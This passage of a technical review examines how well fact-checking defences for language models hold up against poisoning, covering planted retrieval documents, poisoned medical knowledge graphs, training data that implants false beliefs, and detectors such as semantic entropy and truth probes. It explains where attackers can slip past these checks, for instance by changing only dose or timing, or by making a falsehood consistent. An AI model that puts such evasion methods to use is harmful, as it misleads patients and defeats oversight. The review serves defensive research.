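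Si and colleagues did not test the defence against Fact2Fiction or ADMIT, and the results from those attacks suggest that it would do less well against them. The best defence for FEVER in the ADMIT tests also compares documents with the model's own knowledge, and 33% of attacks still succeeded against it. ADMIT's passages build on details in the genuine evidence, so they may not appear isolated. In one case, a passage that flatly denied that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands failed, but one that emphasised The Hague's real role as the seat of government succeeded.

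### Restricting and tracing sources

An operator can also limit which sources can supply evidence. The AVeriTeC collections draw on 397,491 sources, including sites with user-posted material. A medical service could search only national guidelines and peer-reviewed journals, so a planted blog post or forum comment would never reach the model. The restriction does not help if the attacker can edit a permitted source, and it leaves many true claims without evidence.

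In financial reporting, a verifier can check claims against a narrow, reliable source. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a verifier that combines language models with formal rules, and tests it on answers from six models across three datasets, one of them based on company filings. None of the accepted answers that the researchers could assess was wrong, but the evidence is stronger where the verifier accepted more answers. On one dataset, it accepted only ten correct answers from each of two small models, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true precision as low as 69%. For GPT-5.5 on the company filings, it accepted 560 correct answers, which raises the lower limit to 99.3%.

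VeriFin's tests did not include planted evidence, so they do not show how much restricting the sources protects against it. Researchers could measure this directly by running Fact2Fiction or ADMIT against the same fact-checker twice, once with open sources and once with restricted ones. They would also need to count how many true claims the restriction left without evidence.

Tracking provenance means recording where each passage came from, who published it and when it entered the collection. Several of ADMIT's planted passages claim to quote a news agency or the World Health Organization. A model that receives only the text cannot check these attributions, but software with a record of the web address could detect that a passage came from somewhere else. It could also count five passages from one new account as one source instead of five. If an attacker gets a false edit into a trusted site,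 the record will still show a trusted source.

Wu, Liu and colleagues call for defences that track provenance but do not test one. They acknowledge that their experiments supplied only text, whereas real fact-checkers use the source, publisher and date to judge credibility. A system that uses this information well may be harder to deceive than their success rates suggest.

### New events, disputed questions and missing sources

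A verifier may find little evidence about a new event. Aldahoul and Zaki warn that a collection becomes ineffective unless someone keeps updating it. Defences that trust the model's own knowledge may also reject true new information. If a regulator withdraws a drug today, a genuine notice of the withdrawal contradicts what the model learned about the drug in training, and a conflict filter could discard the notice as poison. Benchmarks age as well, because newer models may have seen the claims and their verdicts during training. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark of claims that professional fact-checkers have examined, therefore adds new material every quarter.

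Disputed claims cannot simply be labeled true or false. Medical guidelines, for example, have differed on whether people in their fifties should take aspirin daily to prevent a first heart attack. The AVeriTeC benchmark has a separate label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, but verifiers rarely use it correctly. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second public competition scored above 0.1 on claims with this label or on claims with too little evidence. An attacker could therefore supply a few documents for one side and get a firm verdict on a question that experts have not settled.

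Claims that no public source can settle, such as a statement about a hospital's internal dosing rules, are the easiest targets. Wu, Liu and colleagues divided FEVER claims by how well existing knowledge covered them. The attack succeeded on 52% of the claims for which the model's own verdict, its verdict with retrieved evidence and the correct label all agreed. It succeeded on 98% of the claims for which all three were "not enough information", since nothing contradicted the planted passages.

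The right verdict on such a claim is "not enough information", but models do not always give it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite Joren and colleagues, who found that large models tend to answer even when the evidence is insufficient, while small ones may abstain when it is sufficient. When a model does return "not enough information", the operator still has to decide what to do with the claim. Blocking it would remove many true statements about obscure subjects, and showing it with a warning relies on the reader to look for a source that the verifier could not find.

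## Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Software can check a claim against a knowledge graph by looking up whether the graph contains the matching triplet, such as "aspirin – may treat – ischemic stroke". This requires much less interpretation than reading retrieved passages, which an attacker can write to mislead the verifier. Alber and colleagues proposed such a lookup as a defence against the kind of medical poisoning they had simulated.

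### Looking up the aspirin claim

GPT-4 first reads a passage and lists its medical statements as triplets. From "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke", it extracts "aspirin – treats – hemorrhagic stroke". The researchers told it to leave out vague statements and to prefer a few reliable triplets to many doubtful ones. The software doesn't check what GPT-4 leaves out, so a vaguely worded falsehood can go undetected.

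The wording of a triplet may not match the graph, so an embedding model called MedCPT finds the closest concepts and relation. MedCPT was trained on PubMed searches and the articles that users then clicked, which helps it match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". It also matches "treats" to the graph's relation "may treat". If the graph contains an exact match, the software discards the looser ones, because two terms with similar embeddings can differ in ways that matter to a patient.

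The software then searches the graph for the complete triplet. It does not find "aspirin – may treat – hemorrhagic stroke", so it flags the claim as false.

Without a check for negation, the software would have rejected both the false sentence "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke" and the true sentence "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". A medical graph rarely records what a drug does not do, and the embedding models tended to match "does not treat" to "may treat", so both sentences led to the same lookup. Alber and colleagues added a step that uses spaCy, a language-processing program, to check the relation for a negation. If there is one, the software reverses the result of the lookup, so the true sentence passes.

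As a result, the software accepts any denial of a fact missing from the graph. "Aspirin does not cause Reye's syndrome" is false, but it would pass if the graph had no link between the two. This helps an attacker who wants to deny a drug's side effects. The same gap causes a false alarm when a passage states the missing fact.

### What the published scores imply

The graph comes from BIOS, which its developers compiled automatically from PubMed papers and abstracts. Alber and colleagues removed the synonyms and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. With this graph, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Its precision was 80.3%, its F1 85.7% and its accuracy (the share of all passages it classified correctly) 78.1%. Recall on single triplets was lower, at 81.3%, presumably because a harmful passage can contain several false triplets and detecting one is enough to flag it.

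The researchers repeated the test with two other embedding models: BioClinicalBERT, trained on hospital notes, and BERT-base, trained on general English text. They also repeated it with another graph, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government resource that links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
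|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS with MedCPT | 80.3% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 78.1% | 56% |
| BIOS with BioClinicalBERT | 74.3% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 72.0% | 80% |
| BIOS with BERT-base | 73.6% | 92.8% | 82.1% | 71.1% | 83% |
| UMLS with MedCPT | 72.1% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 69.9% | 92% |

The last column is arithmetic from the published scores and assumes that precision, recall and accuracy describe the same passages. Let h be the share of passages that are harmful, P the precision, R the recall and A the accuracy. The check misses h(1 − R) of all passages and wrongly flags hR(1/P − 1), and together these errors make up 1 − A. For BIOS with MedCPT,

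h = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)] = 0.219 / (0.081 + 0.225) ≈ 0.71

and the false-alarm rate is

hR(1/P − 1) / (1 − h) ≈ 0.161 / 0.285 ≈ 0.56.

So about 71% of the test passages were harmful, and the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. The other three settings also give a harmful share of about 71%, which supports the assumption.

Because so many of the passages are harmful, a high F1 is easy to get. A program that flagged every passage would have a precision of 71%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 83%. BIOS with MedCPT scores only two or three points above that 83%, and the other settings score below it.

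Harmful passages would be much rarer in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 passages were harmful, a check with the same recall and false-alarm rate would flag about 92 of them, along with nearly 5,600 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A hospital could not show such warnings to its staff, though it could use the check to choose which passages to send to a more accurate verifier. More than half of all passages would still need that second check.

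Longer answers would probably trigger false alarms more often. The same arithmetic gives a false-alarm rate of about 48% for a single triplet. If errors were independent, an answer with five true triplets would avoid a false alarm only about 4% of the time (0.52⁵). These rates could differ for a current chatbot's answers.

### Where the errors come from

In an idealized test, Alber and colleagues skipped the extraction step and drew 100,000 samples, taking true triplets directly from the graph and shuffling triplets to make false ones. The F1 was 99.3%, and every flag was correct. The test was easy because the graph contained every true statement by design. Its 416,302 triplets can link at most 0.2% of the possible pairs of concepts, so a shuffled triplet is very unlikely to match one by chance. The lookup therefore works when its input is clean and the graph is complete. Errors on real passages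 must come mostly from extraction, matching the wording, and true facts that the graph lacks.

Better extraction may reduce false alarms considerably. With what the researchers call "manual extraction", F1 on passages was 86.5%, and the false-alarm rate works out to about 22%. But only about half of those passages were harmful, so this was apparently a different set, which may account for some of the improvement.

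UMLS failed because most of its links connect synonyms, which left too few facts of the kind the check needed. Alber and colleagues found no path in the graph from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. With UMLS, the check recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships and flagged nearly everything. This is also why recall was highest with this graph.

Other changes to the algorithm had smaller effects. Detecting negation raised precision on triplets from 79.7% to 82.4% and barely changed recall. Prioritizing exact matches then raised recall from 74.0% to 81.2% but lowered precision to 79.6%. The researchers also wrote a list of relations that exclude each other, such as "may treat" and "contraindication". The list added only 0.1 points to F1, and they left it out of the main experiments because such a list becomes impractical for a graph with many relations.

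A language model could judge each triplet without a graph, and Alber and colleagues designed a comparison in which GPT-4 does this. They instruct GPT-4 to answer "false" when it cannot determine from its training whether a triplet is true, so it may also reject true statements that are unfamiliar. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* that a model used as a judge can hallucinate and that an attacker can poison it too. A separate graph can still catch a falsehood that both the chatbot and the judge have learned.

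NYU Langone describes the graph check as nearly real-time, independent of the model it screens, and easy to run on consumer hardware. Only the lookup can run on consumer hardware, however, since GPT-4 does the extraction on OpenAI's servers. A smaller extractor might remove that dependence. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with open Llama models in their own checker, extraction became only slightly worse.

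### When the graph has no answer

The lookup treats everything absent from the graph as false, which database designers call the closed-world assumption. The assumption is safe for an airline's list of its own flights, because a flight not on the list does not exist, but no medical graph is that complete.

FAITH, the checker that Zhou and colleagues built, makes a weaker assumption. If it can't match a drug or disease in a claim to the graph, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. It also follows chains of links, so a true claim does not need a triplet of its own. This may be why FAITH produced useful results with UMLS, the graph that did worst in the tests by Alber and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also used the 2025 edition of UMLS, which has more than 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts.

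FAITH finds the shortest path between the two concepts in a claim. For a path through concepts e_1 to e_k, joined by relations r_1 to r_(k−1), the claim's score is

W = S / [ Σ e^(100·PR(e_i)) / u(r_(i−1)) + 1 / u(r_(k−1)) ]

where the sum runs over the concepts between the two ends. S is the average cosine similarity between the path's relations and the relation in the claim. PR is PageRank, a measure of how central a concept is in the graph, and u measures how closely a relation is associated with the claim's relation.

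For a direct link, the sum is empty and the score is S × u. If S and u stay the same, adding one rarely linked concept in between cuts the score by about half. If that concept has a PageRank of 0.01, the first term grows by a factor of e, and the score falls to about 27% of the direct link's score. Very general concepts, such as "disease", connect almost everything, so a path through one of them is weak evidence.

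A negative score is supposed to indicate a contradiction, but this only works if S is negative when the graph's relation is the opposite of the claim's. Embeddings don't reliably produce negative values in these cases. The models that matched "does not treat" to "may treat" could also give "treats" and "is contraindicated in" a positive similarity, since the two phrases occur in similar contexts.

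To evaluate FAITH, Zhou and colleagues asked 20 UK clinicians to rate answers to 16 medical questions. Some answers were written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and others were the official ones. FAITH's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.696, which accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings. BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, reached only 0.081. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, and FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%.

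These results concern ordinary errors and a small set of questions, so they do not show how FAITH would handle a planted claim. FAITH also averages its scores over an answer, which gives it the same weakness as FActScore when used as an alarm. A planted claim about a concept missing from the graph does not affect the average, so an operator would need to display unverifiable claims separately.

### Combining a graph with retrieved text

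Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, use a graph only to correct a verifier that reads retrieved text. The verifier estimates the probability p that the text supports a claim. If the software can match the claim to the graph, it also computes a score s for how plausible the graph makes it. It combines the two only when p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, which means that the text appears to support the claim and the graph appears to contradict it. The combined probability is

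p* = σ(β logit(p) + (1 − β) logit(s))

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), σ converts the result back into a probability, and β sets the weight of the text. In all other cases, the software keeps p.

In their example, a model claims that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages do not mention Reye's syndrome, and the text verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.93. The graph's score is 0.05, and the combined probability is 0.18, so the software rejects the claim. This result implies a β of about 0.26, which gives the graph roughly three times the weight of the text.

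The rule could help against planted documents, which make p high for a false claim. It also limits the damage from a poisoned graph, because the graph can only lower a claim's probability. But if the graph does not cover the claim, the verdict depends entirely on the text, which the attacker may have written. Ji and colleagues tested the system on ordinary medical questions without planted documents.

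The graph's coverage depended on its source. The Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph (DRKG), which mainly links drugs, genes and diseases, covered 62.7% of the pairs of concepts in the claims. BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. Coverage also depended on the subject. DRKG covered 78% of the pairs from consumer questions, many of which were about drugs, but 45% of those from questions about research papers.

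According to the paper's summary, the text verifier alone labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted. Adding DRKG raised this to 34.2%, and adding BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, because gaps in a graph can cause true claims to be labelled as contradicted. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage, because the two graphs were scored differently and only BioPortal used the rule limiting when to combine scores. The paper's separate results for three models also average lower than the summary's figures, at about 20%, 21% and 15%, and DRKG halved the rate for one of the models.

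A lower share of contradicted claims does not by itself mean that the verdicts are more accurate, so Ji and colleagues asked people to judge claims on which the verifier changed its verdict after consulting BioPortal. They report that the judges agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text verifier's 63.4% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if the two verdicts were opposites on every claim, as the paper's definition requires. Either the set included other claims or the paper describes the measure incorrectly.

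The breakdown by subject is more useful for deciding where to apply a graph. When the graph changed the text verifier's verdict, it corrected an error in 72% of cases about side effects and 68% of those about treatments. For claims about lifestyle, 23% of the changes made the verdict worse, because the software had found a loose connection between broad concepts.

### What a triplet leaves out

Even a complete graph of simple triplets would miss some dangerous errors. Suppose an answer recommends ten times the correct dose of aspirin after an ischemic stroke. GPT-4 could extract the triplet "aspirin – treats – ischemic stroke", which has no field for the dose, and the answer would pass the lookup because the triplet is true.

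Conditions and exceptions also get lost when a claim is reduced to a triple such as "aspirin – may treat – fever". Aspirin may suit an adult with a fever but endanger a child with flu, and the triple does not distinguish the two cases. Timing matters too, since a drug that helps in the first hours after a stroke may be useless or harmful the next day. An attacker who knows about the check could leave the treatment correct and change only the patient, the dose or the timing.

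A graph can store such details by treating an event as its own concept. A record called "treatment 17", for example, could link separately to a drug, a disease, an age group and a maximum dose. The extractor then has to recover all of these from the answer, and the software has to match them to the right record. Someone also has to enter each added condition. A hospital may find it easier to check doses against an ordinary table of permitted ranges.

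### Old graphs and subjects without one

Outdated facts in a graph can also lead to wrong verdicts. If a regulator withdraws a drug but the graph still lists it as a treatment, the check will pass advice to use it. If a new drug is not yet in the graph, a lookup that treats missing facts as false will flag every true statement about its benefits. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) warns that medical graphs are costly to maintain and may lag behind clinical knowledge.

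Zhang, Wang and Li (2025) address the problem with MedKGent, a medical graph that takes time into account. Five language models did better on seven medical benchmarks when they could retrieve facts from it. This shows that the graph contains useful information, but a verifier must also determine when a claim missing from the graph is false, which these benchmarks do not measure.

Most subjects have no suitable graph, and even in medicine the choice is limited. Alber and colleagues rejected most published biomedical graphs because those graphs focus on genes and other basic science instead of patient care. *A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease* describes building a graph as slow, manual work that depends heavily on experts. A hospital would have to do that work itself to check answers about its own procedures.

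Graph-based checking outside medicine dates back to at least 2015, when Ciampaglia and colleagues rated each claim by the graph paths between its subject and object. Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods often rely on a user submitting one fact at a time and on the graph already containing the people or things named in that fact. Researchers have also often drawn their test claims from the graph itself, which makes the task easier, as in the idealized medical test. Zhou and colleagues suggest law and finance as further uses. Ji and colleagues note that moving their system to another field would require a new graph and retrained models.

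The medical research is mostly about accidental errors. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026), a systematic review, found 12 studies that used knowledge graphs to reduce hallucinations. It describes using the graphs to retrieve facts, guide a model's reasoning, and verify finished answers.

### Poisoning the graph itself

Developers can reduce the cost of a knowledge graph by having software build it from published papers, but an attacker can then publish a paper for the software to read. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested this with Scorpius, an attack they described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. Scorpius generates the abstract of a false medical paper to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease.

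The initial graph, built from 3,818,528 real abstracts, contains 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Software marks the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence and uses the grammar connecting two names to identify their relation. If papers disagree about the relation between two concepts, the graph uses the most common one. Another program then learns embeddings for the concepts and relations and ranks all the drugs by their relevance to a disease.

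The majority rule gives little protection to a pair that no other paper connects, because there are no other sentences to outvote a single false one. When Yang and colleagues added one false link directly to the graph, 64.3% of the promoted drugs ranked among the top ten for the target disease, up from 1.9%. A real attacker would have to introduce the link through a paper. In a simple test of this route, the researchers swapped the names of the drug and disease in real abstracts, and the graph-building software extracted the false link for at least 30% of the pairs.

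Scorpius does better by choosing a link that will influence the ranking but still look plausible, then using language models to write an abstract around it. The link need not join the drug to the disease directly. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million real ones moved the pair from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The generated abstracts had lower perplexity than text from ChatGPT alone, and human evaluators could not easily distinguish them from those written by people.

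The rankings measure the effect on drug discovery. A lookup like that of Alber and colleagues could be even easier to mislead, because it depends on individual triplets. If an attacker added "aspirin – may treat – hemorrhagic stroke" to the graph, a sentence making that false claim would pass. When the software checked the true sentence that aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke, it would find the same triplet, reverse the result because of the negation, and flag the sentence as false. BIOS comes from the same medical literature that Scorpius targets, but Yang and colleagues did not attack BIOS, and its developers' filters might stop a single malicious abstract.

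Yang and colleagues tested two defences. The default defence estimates how trustworthy each extracted link is and removes the doubtful ones. At the strictest setting, it greatly reduced the attack's effect but also removed many real links, which would cause more false alarms in a verifier that treats missing facts as false. The other defence uses GPT-4 to judge the abstracts, but 78.2% of the malicious ones passed even under a strict setting.

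A graph built from preprints, which authors can post without peer review, was easier to poison than one of the same size built from reviewed articles. Larger graphs with more kinds of concepts were more resistant, but the attack still worked on a graph with 120,000 concepts when the defence was weak. Yang and colleagues recommend large, varied graphs built from good sources. They also plan to train a classifier to recognise malicious links and to take publication dates into account.

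Developers could require several independent papers to support a link before adding it to the graph. This would stop an attack that uses a single abstract, but it would also delay real findings that have appeared in only one paper. The delay would matter most for rare and new drugs, which Yang and colleagues found easiest to promote.

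## Looking for falsehood in the model's own signals

Outside references have gaps, and an attacker can plant false documents in a collection or false links in a graph, so some checks don't use them. These checks compare a model's answers with each other or with those of other models, or examine the numbers inside the model. Researchers developed many of them to detect hallucinations, which a model often repeats less consistently than a falsehood it has learned from training text.

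### Asking the same question many times

A model's software picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul et al., 2023) uses this variation to check text from GPT-3 without a database or the model's probabilities. It draws 20 more answers to the same prompt and measures how well they support each sentence of the original answer. The samples should agree on a fact the model has learned well, but they tend to contradict each other when it has learned little about the subject. In one version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. If 15 of the 20 don't, the sentence scores 0.75, which suggests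 it may be false.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the same idea into a measure of uncertainty about meaning. Their software samples ten answers at temperature 1 and groups them. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one answer. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge this. The software then computes the entropy over the groups:

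H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the sampled answers in group c. Suppose someone asks about an obscure drug and the ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning form one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.

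Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact token sequences, which counts a change of wording as uncertainty. The grouping can go wrong, as when the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers to a question about a launch date.

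The simplest version needs only the text of the answers, so even a reader can use it through an API. But ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer, and comparing them costs extra.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If a poisoned model replies that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke in all ten samples, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers about the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained errors, and write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, similarly found that hallucination detectors more generally "detect consistency, not correctness".

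Poisoning can even make an answer look safer. Suppose a clean model has learned little about a rare disease, and ten of its answers to the same question split 4, 3 and 3 among three different claims. Their entropy is 1.09, so an operator who withholds answers with an entropy above 0.5 would withhold these. If an attacker then trains the model to give one false answer every time, the entropy falls to 0 and the operator shows the falsehood to users.

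Sampling is just as weak at detecting falsehoods that come from outside the model. Retrieval software puts the same planted document into the prompt each time, so the samples may all repeat its false claim. If the answer comes from a poisoned semantic cache, every sample is a copy of the same stored text.

The method does better against a falsehood that the model has only partly learned. If the model gives the false answer with probability q, the chance that all ten samples contain it is q¹⁰, or about 35% for q = 0.9 and 3% for q = 0.7. Seven false answers and three true ones give an entropy of 0.61, which would set off the operator's alarm. The entropy would be the same if the true answer were in the majority, so a person or verifier with access to evidence still has to check which answer is true.

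Consistent errors are also common without an attacker. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The base versions only continue text. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base versions gave 38 to 104 such answers, while the tuned versions gave 560 to 2,061.

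When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, the tuned models repeated the same invented name every time for 68.4% of their confident errors. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on tuned ones. Five remedies that need no retraining, including a second round in which the model corrects itself, removed at most about 8% of the confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the correct answers.

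The AUC of 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the results of Farquhar and colleagues, who got 0.78 to 0.81, also with instruction-tuned models. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes the samples more alike, and they concentrated on confident errors, which are the hardest for the method to detect. Their counts also suggest that sampling could catch more errors than an AUC of 0.51 implies. Confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers. The models gave the rest lower probabilities, so repeated samples are more likely to differ.

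### How a truth probe works

A probe reads a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes text. To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they have labelled true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations h at one layer, usually for the last token. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

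P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The probe is called linear because it uses only a weighted sum of the activations. To check a new statement, the software runs it through the model and applies the same weights.

The labels record only whether the probe's training statements are true. The probe's classification of "Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke" depends on whether the model's activations for that sentence resemble its activations for true sentences. If an attacker's text in the model's training data has changed those activations enough, the probe will classify the falsehood as true.

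*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true, in which case they would share the main weakness of a perplexity filter. The paper's probes transferred well from plain text to chat format, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on two models, but these tests used ordinary facts.

Researchers also use probes to detect lies, meaning answers that contradict what the model would normally say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) establishes each model's "default belief" by sampling five answers from the model acting as a helpful assistant. It then discards every question on which the default answer is wrong. This is reasonable for a study of lying, but it excludes cases where an attacker has changed the default answer. Lie detectors may work better against attacks that use a trigger,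 because the model still gives the true answer when the trigger is absent.

### How much repetition changes an answer

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured what happens inside a model as it trains on repeated falsehoods. They studied continual pretraining, in which a developer updates a finished model with newer text. For each fact, they wrote a true and a plausible false answer, such as "puck" and "ball" for the object that hockey players hit, and put them into texts that resembled news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and academic writing. They call a model's preference between the two answers its belief, and measure it as

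ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

A negative value means the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The paper also uses a "logit lens", which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. This shows at which layer the false answer becomes more likely than the true one.

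Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, were trained on texts about 52 facts, and the share of texts that gave the false answer was varied. The last column of the table shows the average preference for the true answer at layer 36.

| Share of texts with the false answer | Questions answered with the planted falsehood | Late-layer preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
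| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | about −7.3 |

The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the models switched from the true answer to the false one without becoming much less certain. This is the worst case for detecting falsehoods by repeated sampling.

These shares are not comparable with the 0.001% in Alber and colleagues' experiments, because the training text here was only about the chosen facts. At 50%, true and false statements about those facts were equally common, yet most answers did not become false, probably because the models had learned these well-known facts in earlier training. A little-known fact would have less earlier text to counter the false statements. A 2025 workshop abstract, also titled *Layer of Truth*, reports that beliefs flip after "minimal" exposure, but the detailed results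 at 10% are less alarming.

Beliefs changed abruptly, and a model's preference could stay stable over many checkpoints (copies saved during training) before reversing between one and the next. When all the training texts were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at 100,000 tokens, but their settings allow up to 1,024 tokens per step, so the total could be as high as about a million.

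When at least half of the texts were false, the change appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36, though this varied between facts. In a question with zebra and okapi as the possible answers, the false answer was ahead by layer 9, while in the question about the fastest animal, "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until layer 26.

A developer could build a monitor by computing ΔLL for a fixed list of facts at every checkpoint and checking the late layers for early signs of a reversal. At a share of 50%, the late-layer average was already negative even though fewer than a third of the answers were false. The internal preference may have moved before the answers did, or a few strongly reversed facts may have pulled the average down. Because the reversals are abrupt, the developer would have to measure often. The monitor would also cover only the facts on its list, and that list is a small outside source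 of truth.

A general measure of how much each layer has changed would be less useful. The clean and poisoned models' activations stayed highly similar overall, since the poison changed only a small part of what the models had learned.

Poisoning was probably easier to detect in this experiment than it would be in practice. The poisoned models did much worse on a test of commonsense reasoning, while continued training without poison lowered scores only slightly. After more than 1,000 steps, the poisoned models' explanations of false answers also broke down into repeated phrases. An attacker whose falsehoods made up a small part of a large, varied update would probably cause fewer of these side effects.

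Asking in another language may help. When the researchers asked models trained on English falsehoods the same questions in Russian, fewer answers were correct, but more of the other answers were unclear and fewer gave the planted falsehood. Disagreement between languages could therefore be a reason to check an answer, though an attacker could also plant the falsehood in several languages.

### How deep a planted belief goes

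A model might repeat a planted sentence while the rest of what it has learned still contradicts it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for such contradictions in *Believe It or Not*. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 one false fact at a time, using three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit of the weights, and further training on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

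Editing the weights produced the shallowest beliefs. The model's answers often reflected one part of the false fact but not its consequences, so related questions could expose the edit. Deployers can use such questions as a simple check on a downloaded model. If the model answers that insulin treats low blood sugar, for example, the deployer can ask what happens to a patient's blood sugar after an overdose of insulin.

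Training on documents implanted falsehoods more deeply. A model trained to state that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F also used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Telling the models that they had been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles reduced the false answers only slightly. Debating another model did not reliably change their answers. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made no consistent difference up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself. Asking a poisoned model to double-check its answer is therefore a weak defence.

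The least plausible falsehoods were easier to expose. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

Slocum and colleagues then applied a truth probe trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. After the model had been trained on the false documents, the probe classified most of the planted statements as true and the corresponding real facts as false. This reversal failed to occur only for the most implausible claims. An operator who relied on the probe would therefore have missed most of the planted falsehoods and flagged true statements instead.

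A stricter probe did better. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added 20 unplanted facts. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed three of the five about events before the end of the model's original training data and all of those about later events. A false claim that a regulator has just approved a new use for aspirin would be one about later events.

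Even the successes may not carry over to a real attack. Training the stricter probe required other falsehoods planted in the same model, and a defender seldom has a labelled set of an attacker's falsehoods. The probe also seems to have relied on quirks of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did. An attacker's documents may not have the same quirks.

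Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different method, a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into words. They measured how strongly "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and similar words appeared while the model processed an answer. This signal was strong when the original Qwen3-8B processed a false fact. A model trained on documents about one false fact still produced the signal for other false facts, but not for that one.

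The researchers also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a prompt before each document stating the false fact. The model learned to accept new false facts stated in the prompt, and the lens found almost no sign of falsehood there either. The lens is therefore least effective when training has made the model believe a false fact.

Training on one false fact did leave a side effect that a monitor might use. The researchers measured how well each model separated 24 real things from 24 fictional ones, some famous and some newly invented. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, although their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed. But each was trained on 10,000 documents about its fact, and fewer documents in a larger training set might not have the same effect. The model trained on thousands of facts kept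 most of the ability, so a good score does not rule out poisoning.

### Agreement between different models

Sampling one model repeatedly reproduces whatever falsehoods it has learned, so some researchers also query other models. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* describes SAC3, a method that rewords the question and compares answers across models to find errors that one model makes consistently.

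This would be a very strong check if the models made their errors independently. Suppose three models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, and that a model that errs picks one of the three wrong options at random. The chance that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729. The chance that all three give the same wrong answer is

0.1³ × (1/3)² ≈ 0.00011.

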